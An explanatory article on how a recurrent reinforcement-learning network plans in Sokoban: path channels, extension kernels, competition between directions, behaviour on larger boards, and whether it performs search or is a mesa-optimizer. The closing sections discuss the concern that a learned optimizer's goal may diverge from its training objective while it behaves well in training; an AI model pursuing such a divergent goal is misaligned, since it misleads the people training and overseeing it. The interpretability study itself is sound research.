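If speed and strength on arrival decide the winner, the network should sometimes choose a longer route even without a seeded state. Turn kernels are weaker than linear ones, so a winding route of six pushes could lose to a straighter detour of eight. A longer route could also win if more of it lies in line with the box or the target, because the encoder makes its first marks there. Counting how often the network chooses the longer route on ordinary levels would test the explanation much more broadly than the seeded level does.

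Some choices seem unrelated to the routes. Taufeeque and colleagues report that slightly changing an obstacle's shape, or moving the agent by one square, can change which plan the network picks, and that these changes do not depend on which plan is best. A mechanism that amplifies small leads will be sensitive to small disturbances when two routes are nearly tied. Some encoder kernels for the box-movement channels respond to the agent, so moving it changes the first marks. The network also sends each channel's average and maximum to every square on the board, so a local change can affect distant squares.

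This could explain a changed choice between two nearly equal routes, but not why an irrelevant detail would outweigh a real difference between them or favour one route rather than the other. Part of the answer may lie in the channels that nobody has labelled. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that some of these apply rules of thumb that strengthen or weaken a path by adding or subtracting activation, but they have not worked out what the rules are.

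### From the chosen path to the next move

Inhibition between directions cannot settle every choice. If a box could go down through either of two neighbouring columns, both paths would be in the same box-down channels. The kernel that copies planned pushes from L1H17 into the agent-down channel L1H18 helps the network choose between them. Its main weight applies to the square below, where the box is, and the weights on either side have the opposite sign, so each path slightly weakens the other as the network copies them.

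As a made-up example, suppose the two columns hold 0.8 and 0.6, and each loses half of the other's value. The copies are then 0.5 and 0.2, so the stronger path goes from being a third stronger than the weaker one to being 2.5 times as strong.

The network then has to find the one move that comes next. The agent-movement channels hold the agent's whole route, and the grid next-action channels extract the first move from it, partly by subtracting the box's path from the agent's. The example with two pushes down and two pushes right shows why this works. The agent starts at (1,3), above the box:

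```
            agent-down      box-down      difference
column        2    3         2    3         2    3
row 1         .    1         .    .         .    1
row 2         .    1         .    1         .    0
row 3         1    .         .    1         1   −1
```

While the agent pushes a box down, it follows one square behind, so its path and the box's path overlap everywhere except at their ends. After the subtraction, the agent's own square is the only positive one left in column 3. The mark at (3,2) also remains, because the agent will later step down there on its way round the box.

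Another signal, from channel L2H27, separates the current move from later ones. At the first tick of each step, L2H27 detects the agent's square and raises the forget gate there in all four grid next-action channels, so activation can build up on that square over the ticks of the step. For moves to the right, the long-term channel L2H21 also subtracts moves far in the future.

L2H27 raises the forget gate for all four directions alike, so the network needs a second round of inhibition. The agent-movement channels for each direction inhibit the next-action channels for the other three. By the second tick, the next-action channel for the coming move is strongly active on the agent's square. The network then takes the largest value in that channel and spreads it across the matching pooled next-action channel, and the final layers read the move from there.

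## Does the account hold on larger boards and in other trained networks?

On larger boards the same channels and kernels still build plans, but the plans fade after 10 to 15 squares. Strengthening the kernels lets the network plan further. Four other networks with the same design, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and extension kernels. Networks of other designs show evidence of plans, but not of the kernels that build them.

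### Reading moves from a larger board

The convolutional layers of DRC(3,3) can run on a board of any size because they apply the same kernels at every square. But the fully connected part that picks the move takes exactly 3,200 inputs, and a 20 by 20 board produces 12,800. Taufeeque et al. (2024) therefore replaced this part, which has 0.8 million parameters, with a readout that has only 135.

The readout starts with four linear probes, one for each move. At every square, each probe takes the 32 numbers in layer 2's hidden state and outputs a score for its move being the next one. The readout then combines the scores from all the squares into a single number per move:

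```
total = 1.21 · (mean score)  −  0.06 · (highest score)
        + 0.21 · (share of squares with a positive score)  +  b
```

The constant b is different for each move. The team fitted it and the three weights on 3,000 levels to make the readout agree as often as possible with the part it replaced. The readout has 135 parameters in total, made up of four probes with 32 weights each, three weights for combining the scores, and four constants. Most of the weight is on the mean, which makes sense because the pooled next-action channels spread the next move over the whole board, whatever its size.

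On medium levels, the readout picks the same move as the original 77.9% of the time. If every disagreement ruined the level, the agent would almost never complete a thirty-move solution, so many disagreements must be harmless. The agent can often make two moves in either order, and the network updates its plan after each move. Still, when the network fails on a large board, the cause could be the readout rather than the plan.

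The team tried this version of the network on levels that people had designed, from a collection by Borgar Þorsteinsson.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The drop is partly due to difficulty, since many of the larger levels are also harder. In the Sokoban Jr. 1 set, the network solved 14 of the 19 levels larger than 10 by 10, including one of 18 by 21. In the set named Sokoban, it solved none of 48. On most sets, two to four thinking steps helped and more did not. However, the network solved one level only after 128 thinking steps. It solved another with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

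### Where plans fade

To separate size from difficulty, the team built zig-zag levels, in which the agent must push boxes from the left side of the board through vertical lanes to targets on the right. These levels are long but simple, and can be made any size. The network solved them up to 15 by 15, with five lanes, but failed at 16 by 16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it had. On these larger levels, it got the boxes through some of the lanes but could not find the rest of the route.

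The path channels show why the network has trouble with larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues examined enlarged versions of the level they had used to study backtracking. The network solves the level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. At 40 by 40, the activations weakened as a path extended, and the path stopped after 10 to 15 squares. The network was trained only on boards with a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, so its weights never had to extend a path further than such a board requires.

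If the kernels are too weak, strengthening them should help. The researchers multiplied the weights of the recurrent kernels in all three layers by 1.2, without retraining. They scaled both the kernels applied to the layer beneath and those applied to the layer's own previous state. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and the backtracking level up to 40 by 40.

A simplified calculation shows how such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose each new square on a path receives 0.8 times the activation of the previous square, starting from 1. Scaling the weights by 1.2 raises this factor to 0.96, and scaling them by 1.4 raises it to 1.12.

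| Squares along the path | Original (0.8) | Scaled by 1.2 (0.96) | Scaled by 1.4 (1.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.82 | at the limit |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.66 | at the limit |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.54 | at the limit |
| 40 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | at the limit |

The limit is 1 because hidden-state activations cannot exceed it. The 0.8 is invented, and the real gates don't multiply by a fixed factor, but the three columns match what the researchers saw. The original network's plans fade quickly. With a factor of 1.2 they last much longer, though they still fade on much larger boards.

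With a factor above 1, neither paths nor stray marks fade. In the last column, a stray mark of 0.1 would reach the limit after 21 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues scaled the weights by 1.4 on the 40 by 40 backtracking level, the plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and at random. Some fading may therefore be useful because it removes wrong marks.

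Fading also explains why thinking steps made no difference on the large zig-zag levels. If each square settles at a fraction of its neighbour's value, the far end of a long path stays weak however many extra steps the network runs. Extra steps could have helped if the paths were only growing slowly.

The paper is inconsistent about which factor worked. According to the main text, a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level. According to the appendix, which describes the experiment in detail, 1.2 worked and 1.4 failed. The appendix is more likely to be right, since it gives the results for both factors and shows the activations.

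According to the appendix, the researchers scaled every recurrent kernel, although the main text describes the scaled weights as the path extension kernels. They also tried scaling only the path channels' kernels and scaling all the network's weights, and both worked less well. If weak path extension were the only problem, scaling the path channels' kernels should have been enough. One possible reason it wasn't is that a path also needs stop signals from other channels, such as those that mark targets, and these signals have to be strengthened along with the path.

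The steering result is good evidence that fading caused these failures. The steered network used the same encoder and 135-parameter readout as before, so neither can have made the levels unsolvable. But the evidence comes from only two level designs, and the researchers do not report how the steered network does on ordinary 10 by 10 levels. A factor of 1.2 could make the network worse there by preserving some wrong paths that would otherwise have faded.

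### Four more networks

Almost everything so far about path channels comes from one network. Training starts from random weights, so another run could have learned a different method. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, using an automatic rule to label the channels.

For each channel, the rule measures how well its activation predicts future moves of the boxes or the agent in each direction. It tries several shifts and both signs, and labels the channel if the AUC is above 0.95. A channel is long-term if it predicts moves 10 to 50 steps ahead and does better at 50 steps than at the next step. It is short-term if it predicts moves within 10 steps and does better at the next step than at 50.

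| Network | Box | Agent | Long-term | Short-term | Grid next-action | Pooled next-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| A | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 26.8 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 29.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The long-term and short-term columns divide up the same box and agent channels.

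For the main network, the table lists 31 box channels and 7 agent channels, while the researchers had counted 20 and 10 by hand. The paper labels this row "Manual", but it seems to hold the automatic counts, because it lists three grid next-action channels. The researchers had identified four of these by hand, and they report that the rule found three of them.

They do not explain the difference in the counts, but it probably comes from how the two methods treat mixed channels. People put channels that merged several directions in the combined group. The rule has no such group and only checks whether a channel predicts one kind of move well enough, so it can count a combined channel as a box channel. L1H4 is a likely example, since its sign separates pushes to the left from pushes to the right. The rule may also miss some agent channels, because several of them mark only moves in which the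 agent pushes nothing and so are worse at predicting the agent's moves in general.

Overall, the rule's box and agent labels agree with the hand labels at an F1 score of 73.7%. Two lists of 38 channels with 28 in common would give this score. The rule's list has 38 channels, and so does the hand-made list if it includes the eight next-action channels, which the appendix also lists under the agent's directions. On this reading, about a quarter of the rule's labels do not match the hand labels. The other four networks should therefore be compared with the 31 and 7 channels that the rule finds in the main network, not with the hand count.

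By that standard the five networks are similar, although network A has fewer box channels and only two long-term channels. In the main network, people found at least one long-term box channel for each direction. Two channels could not cover all four directions unless each held more than one. Network A may handle crossing boxes differently, or the rule may have missed some of its long-term channels.

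The researchers then averaged the kernels between the labelled channels. In every network, the averages were high in the direction a path extends and near zero elsewhere, for both forward and backward chains. This is the strongest part of the replication because it tests the weights themselves, not only what the channels predict.

The evidence for inhibition between directions is less uniform. The researchers write in the text that "most" of the networks have positive weights from each direction to itself and "negative or weaker" weights between directions, but in the caption to the same results they attribute this pattern to all of the networks. The word "weaker" matters because a weak positive weight does not inhibit anything. With such weights, one of two supported directions could still end up ahead, but neither would suppress the other.

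The comparison is also narrower than the study of the main network. It covers the channels, the straight extension kernels and the inhibition, but not the kernels that turn corners or the negative values that travel back from walls. The researchers did not edit the channels of the other four networks to see whether the agents' moves changed.

### When the inhibition appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked at when the main network acquired the inhibition between directions. They took copies of the network saved during training and averaged the weights between the short-term box-movement channels in each. In the formula below, "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself, and "cross" is the average weight from one direction to another.

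```
           self − cross
WTA  =  ------------------
         |self| + |cross|
```

The measure is +1 when directions support themselves and inhibit one another, and −1 when they do the opposite. For the first 10 million moves of training, the average weights for self-support and inhibition were both close to zero, and the measure was about −1. The measure then rose quickly and reached +1 by about 19 million moves, less than 1% of the 2-billion-move run. It stayed at +1 while the average weights grew to about 0.5 for self-support and 0.2 for inhibition.

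The change looks more sudden than it was because the measure does not depend on the size of the weights when the two averages have opposite signs. It is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1 for a self weight of 0.01 and a cross weight of −0.01, and 0.7 / 0.7 = 1 for the final values. The jump shows when the sign changed, but weights as small as 0.01 would hardly affect which path wins. The −1 at the start is equally uninformative, since it could come from random weights very close to zero.

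The network also kept improving long after 19 million moves. In FAR.AI's training runs, DRC(3,3) solved 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million moves, 66.6% after 500 million and 76.6% at the end. The stronger weights may account for some of this improvement, and parts of the network that the measure does not cover may account for the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the extension kernels also emerge in a distinct phase, but they measured only the weights for support and inhibition.

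Bush and colleagues studied when their agent began to plan during training. They saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the planned moves and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the agent reliably benefited from thinking steps only once the probes could read its plans well.

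A correlation across training is weak evidence by itself, since almost everything about a network improves as it trains. The timing is stronger evidence, because the benefit of thinking steps was unreliable until the plans were readable, as expected if thinking steps work by improving the plan. The same team found that the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point when it became able to use that time to refine its plans.

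The two timelines are compatible. The inhibition takes its final form by 19 million moves in one network, and planning appears within the first 50 million in the other. In FAR.AI's network, too, most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within 70 million moves. But these are different agents, and nobody has compared the weights and the benefit of thinking steps in the same saved copies. Doing so could show whether the agent starts to benefit from extra thinking steps when the weights change sign or only later, when they are large enough to determine which path it chooses.

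### Networks with other designs

Taufeeque and colleagues note that they reverse-engineered only the DRC, and only on Sokoban. A transformer or an ordinary convolutional network might learn another method. For other designs, the evidence comes mainly from probes, which can detect a plan without showing how the network made it.

| Network | Game | Evidence of plans | Extension kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
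| Five DRC(3,3) networks from FAR.AI | Sokoban | Read from path channels | Found in all five |
| Bush and colleagues' DRC(3,3) | Sokoban | Probes and edits | Not examined |
| DRC(1,1) | Sokoban | Probes and thinking steps | Not examined |
| ResNet | Sokoban | Probes | Not examined |

Of the other trained networks, DRC(1,1) is the most similar to DRC(3,3). Its single recurrent layer runs once per move, whereas DRC(3,3) makes nine layer updates per move. Its plans are shorter, as expected if paths grow through the kernels. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box probe on DRC(1,1) that reached an F1 score of 72.3%. The probe predicted the next few pushes well and distant ones less well. Thinking steps improved the plan and raised the solve rate on medium levels from 28.1% to 33.9%. The agent also paced in loops, and thinking steps removed more than 60% of the early ones.

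When DRC(3,3) has more thinking steps, the additional levels it solves tend to have longer solutions, but for DRC(1,1) the length stayed about the same. This difference fits the account less well, because slow growth alone would predict that more time allows longer routes in both networks. Perhaps paths in DRC(1,1) fade before they get that far, as they do in DRC(3,3) on large boards. This would be easier to check in DRC(1,1) than in the larger network, because its single recurrent layer has far fewer kernels to read.

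The ResNet differs more, because it works out its plan from scratch for every image. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe reached an F1 score of 84.5% on it and predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. As expected, the plan did not improve during the level, but it did improve from layer to layer in the early and middle parts of the network. The best single layer had an F1 score of only 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan.

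A ResNet could also build a path square by square, with each layer adding to the work of the one before. But each layer has its own weights, so the ResNet would have to learn an extension kernel many times over, whereas DRC(3,3) uses the same kernels at every tick. Training might just as easily produce a method that treats each layer differently. We can't tell which it learned from the high probe score, because any method that ended with the right pushes marked on the right squares would score the same. The team describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but they present only predictions for it, with no edits to its activations.

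Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, in DRC agents with no extra ticks or with more than three, and in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, a small version of the arcade game. The Mini PacMan result matters most for how far the account might extend, because that game has no boxes to push. An agent could still mark its own route on the board, but it could not use chains that start at boxes and targets. Bush and colleagues regard it as an open question whether agents in general learn to plan across environments.

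The small network that fills dead ends in mazes, from FAR.AI's earlier experiment, comes closest to showing the same kind of mechanism in another design. It also handled a maze more than three times as wide as those it was trained on. But we can't tell from its output alone whether it has separate channels for each direction, as DRC(3,3) does.

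## Is this search, and does the network have a value function?

DRC(3,3) marks several routes for a box, weakens those that run into walls and keeps one, which counts as search on a loose definition. A stricter definition also requires the network to score each plan by how well it would turn out. It is less clear that the strength of a marked path is such a score.

### Three conditions for planning

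Researchers usually reserve the word "planning" for systems with an explicit model of their environment, such as the game-playing program MuZero. A model-free agent could never qualify. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues therefore drop that requirement and set three conditions:

- The agent forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
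- It evaluates the plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

Their probes are evidence that the agent forms plans, and their edits, which sent it along longer routes, are evidence that it acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, and they describe it as "suggestive". It consists mainly of examples, such as one in which the agent changed which target it meant to push the leftmost box to. They also gave the agent five thinking steps on 1,000 levels and compared its plan at each of the 15 ticks with what it went on to do. The plan matched the agent's later actions better after more ticks. Evaluating plans would produce this improvement, but so could extending a plan without comparing it with anything.

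The path channels in FAR.AI's network strengthen the case that the network evaluates plans. A chain of marks in these channels predicts where a box will be after each push. If the chain reaches a wall, it turns negative there and weakens. The network thus drops a plan because of what would happen if it followed the plan.

However, the only consequences anyone has traced are whether the box can keep moving and whether it reaches a target. Many Sokoban mistakes are different, such as pushing one box where it blocks the next. Bush and colleagues found that their agent avoided this mistake in the corridor levels when given thinking time, so something in it must detect the problem, but they did not identify the mechanism.

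### Four parts of a search algorithm

Taufeeque and colleagues list four things that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for deciding which states to explore next, and a value function for choosing a plan at the end. Classical programs fill in the last two differently. A* always explores the position *n* with the lowest total of

```
steps taken to reach n  +  estimated steps from n to the goal
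```

and judges a finished plan by its actual length. The chess program Stockfish explores promising moves first so that it can discard weak branches early, and it scores the positions where it stops with a learned evaluation function.

According to the same appendix, parts of DRC(3,3) correspond to all four.

| Part | Closest match in DRC(3,3) | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| States | The current board, plus marks for planned moves | The whole board as it would be after several moves |
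| Transition model | Plan extension kernels | Effects of one box on another, and whether the agent can get behind a box |
| Heuristic | Going straight before turning, and growing towards nearby boxes and targets | The rules for harder choices |
| Value function | Strength of activation along a path | Plan length and expected reward |

The largest difference is in the states. If each of four boxes has three possible routes, a program that searched over whole-board plans would have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations to consider, even before deciding the order of the pushes. The network has to mark only 12 routes, and it can extend all of them at once. But it has no tree that records which routes belong to the same plan. If two boxes approach one target from opposite sides, their routes need not share a square, so inhibition between directions at a square would not detect the conflict.

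Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no correlation between how much thinking time the network needed on a level and how many positions A* had to explore. Levels with longer solutions did tend to need more thinking time. A network that extends every route in parallel should behave this way, because extra alternatives take no extra time but extra distance does.

The missing heuristics may be in the 21 unlabelled channels. Taufeeque and colleagues call these channels "heuristics" because they sometimes matter and seem to be used on harder levels, although their table of labels describes them as "not very useful". They are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the agent's move only through the short-term path channels, since several of the short-term path channels predict the next move with an AUC above 99%. Accurate prediction doesn't prove this, because a channel can predict a move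 very well without being its only cause.

### Why path strength looks like value

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given state onwards. A Q function makes the same estimate for each action the agent could take there:

```
Q(s, a) = r1 + γ · r2 + γ² · r3 + ...
```

Here r1, r2 and so on are the rewards that follow action a in state s, and γ discounts later rewards. In this network's training, γ was 0.97.

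Path channels have a similar format. If we treat "a box on this square" as the state and a push as the action, the channels hold a number for each pair. The numbers also spread much as they would in value iteration, a standard way to compute a Q function, which repeats the update

```
Q(s, a)  ←  r + γ · (largest Q at the next state)
```

until the numbers stop changing. Each round carries the reward at the target one step further back. In the network, the backward extension kernels carry activation one square back from the target at each update, and inhibition between directions roughly does the job of picking the largest. Bad news spreads as well, since a negative value at a wall weakens the squares that lead to it.

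Path strength also affects which route the network chooses, as a value should. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that a channel that detected a risky push could therefore change the plan just by subtracting activation from the path containing that push.

### Where the comparison fails

The simplest check is to compare the values that a true value function would assign to two routes, one of 7 pushes and one of 13, when only one box is left and no walking is needed between pushes. Each push loses 0.1 points, and the last one earns 11 (1 for reaching the target and 10 for completing the level).

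| Route | Total reward | With 3% discount per move |
|---|---|---|
| 7 pushes | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| 13 pushes | 9.7 | 6.5 |

The short route is better either way. Yet when the researchers started the network with both routes drawn to within two squares of completion, the longer, 13-push route won. They conclude that path strength does not reflect a plan's length.

In a level from the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent also disregarded length when choosing its own path. It could walk to a box by two equally good paths. It took three steps along the right-hand one, then turned round and took the left-hand one instead. From where it turned, the right-hand path was six moves shorter. If the agent had chosen by a score that penalized each step, it would have stayed on the right-hand path.

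When a chain starts at a box, its activation fades with distance from the box, whereas discounting makes value fall with distance from the reward. Activation also differs from a value because the forward kernels make it depend on how the box would get to a square, while a value depends only on what happens afterwards. In the June 2025 version, Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge this difference and describe a plan's effective value as an equilibrium that the activations settle into along the path.

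The competition between directions also seems to favour "down" over "right" in a tie, whereas a value function would give two equally good routes the same score.

The network does compute a value in the ordinary sense. Its final part, called the critic, outputs an estimate of future reward, which the training algorithm uses. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to read this estimate from the hidden and cell states. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of its variation, depending on the layer, and probes that read only each channel's average did almost as well. The researchers think the probes indirectly measured how many squares the agent would step on, because the number of remaining steps nearly determines the remaining reward.

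Probes that read one square at a time explained only 41.0% to 79.2%. The team looked for separate values for different plans in these probes and found none. So the network can estimate the reward for its current plan, but there is no evidence that it estimates and compares the rewards of alternative plans. It could not use the critic's output for this comparison, because that output does not feed back into the recurrent layers.

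Path strength therefore seems closer to a measure of how well established a route is, that is, whether it connects a box to a target and whether anything blocks it. This usually agrees with value, because a route that connects a box to a target earns reward. But the fact that the strongest path wins isn't enough to make path strength a value function, since by that standard any network with competing signals would have one. A better test would be to force the agent along each of several workable routes and check whether the initial path strengths predict the rewards it gets.

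### A change of title

The June 2025 version of the paper was titled *Interpreting learned search*, with a subtitle about finding a transition model and a value function. In its abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues called the path activations "analogous to a *value function*" and wrote that the size of these activations determined when the network backtracked and which branch survived. They also listed ways the network differed from classical search, including that it handled boxes separately.

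The ICLR 2026 version is titled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels: a Mechanistic Description of Planning in a Sokoban RNN*. Its abstract mentions neither search nor a value function. It now says that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model" and calls the algorithm "planning-like". The body of the paper compares path activations to a Q function, but notes that the activations lack discounting and a per-step penalty, and that the competition between directions is biased.

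Both versions describe the same mechanisms but use different names for them. The newer wording fits the evidence better, particularly the result with the 13-push route. But Taufeeque and colleagues did not drop the older reading entirely. In their conference slides, they still refer to "sort of a value function" and present the network as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

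Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. The concern is that its goal may differ from the one it was trained on, even if it behaves well during training. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Useful behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer by this definition, and their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does no optimizing.

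FAR.AI's researchers have claimed this since 2024, when Taufeeque and colleagues presented the network in a blog post as the clear-cut example that the field had lacked. They cautioned in the same post that the network may not behave as a utility maximizer, a system that consistently chooses whatever scores highest by a single measure. In their June 2025 paper, they went further and answered the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist "in the affirmative". The word "agentic" distinguishes their example from an earlier claim that transformers carry out linear regression on the examples in their input, which they consider "hardly agentic behavior".

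Their definitions are less strict than the original one. In the slides, a mesa-optimizer is an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. DRC(3,3) fits this definition fairly well, since training produced it and it works out how to get boxes onto targets.

The network can also reasonably be said to search under the 2019 definition, at least among routes for a single box. It is less clear that it has the explicit objective the definition requires. In A*, a programmer can replace only the measure it uses to compare routes, and the program will then find, for example, the route with the fewest turns. In DRC(3,3), the same kernels construct the routes and determine how strong they are. No known part scores finished routes and could be swapped for another. Calling "connect each box to a target" the network's objective would stretch the word "explicit", although the network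 does represent where the targets are.

Bush and colleagues' edits are some evidence for search. When they marked the squares of the short route as "never", their agent worked out a longer one, much as a search program would if given a new obstacle. Reflexes tied to particular board patterns would be less likely to produce a complete new route. But the edit changed which routes were available and did not change the goal.

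The answer also matters less if the definition is easy to meet. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls the small maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too narrow to make it very useful for studying more capable systems. DRC(3,3) handles a much harder problem, but its goals are almost as narrow, since it pushes boxes to wherever the image shows targets.

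Taufeeque and colleagues identify one mismatch between the learned goal and the training reward, which they regard as benign. Training penalised every step, but the path activations don't depend on a route's length. The learned goal differs from the intended one only if these activations represent a goal. If they measure how complete a route is, the network may just have learned a method that takes little computation and usually finds short routes.

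### Could it still be heuristics?

Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious in their 2024 paper, where they defined search as considering many plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the best. They thought the network's behaviour strongly suggested search, but they could not rule out "multi-step heuristics", rules that take several updates to compute but don't compare plans. They considered their probes conclusive evidence of a plan but "very little evidence" of search, because they had not found the network representing several plans at once or a mechanism for choosing between them.

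They gave one argument against the network using a heuristic that benefits from extra time only because each convolution covers a limited area. The ResNet covers much more of the board in a single pass but plays worse, and the recurrent network has a shortcut that spreads information across the board. They called this weak evidence, and it is, partly because the two networks differ in many other ways and partly because the shortcut carries only averages and maxima.

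The later work supplies both missing pieces for a single box. Two routes are active together on the level built to have a tie, and removing the kernels between the two directions leaves both active. A rule that produced only one route would not behave like this. Each kernel is still a simple rule, but so is each step of any search program, and it matters more that the kernels together produce alternatives and eliminate some of them.

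It is still unclear whether the network uses search to plan a whole level. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. They cannot explain how it decides when to switch. It might compare different orders of pushes or follow learned rules about which box to move next, and the mechanisms traced so far are consistent with both.
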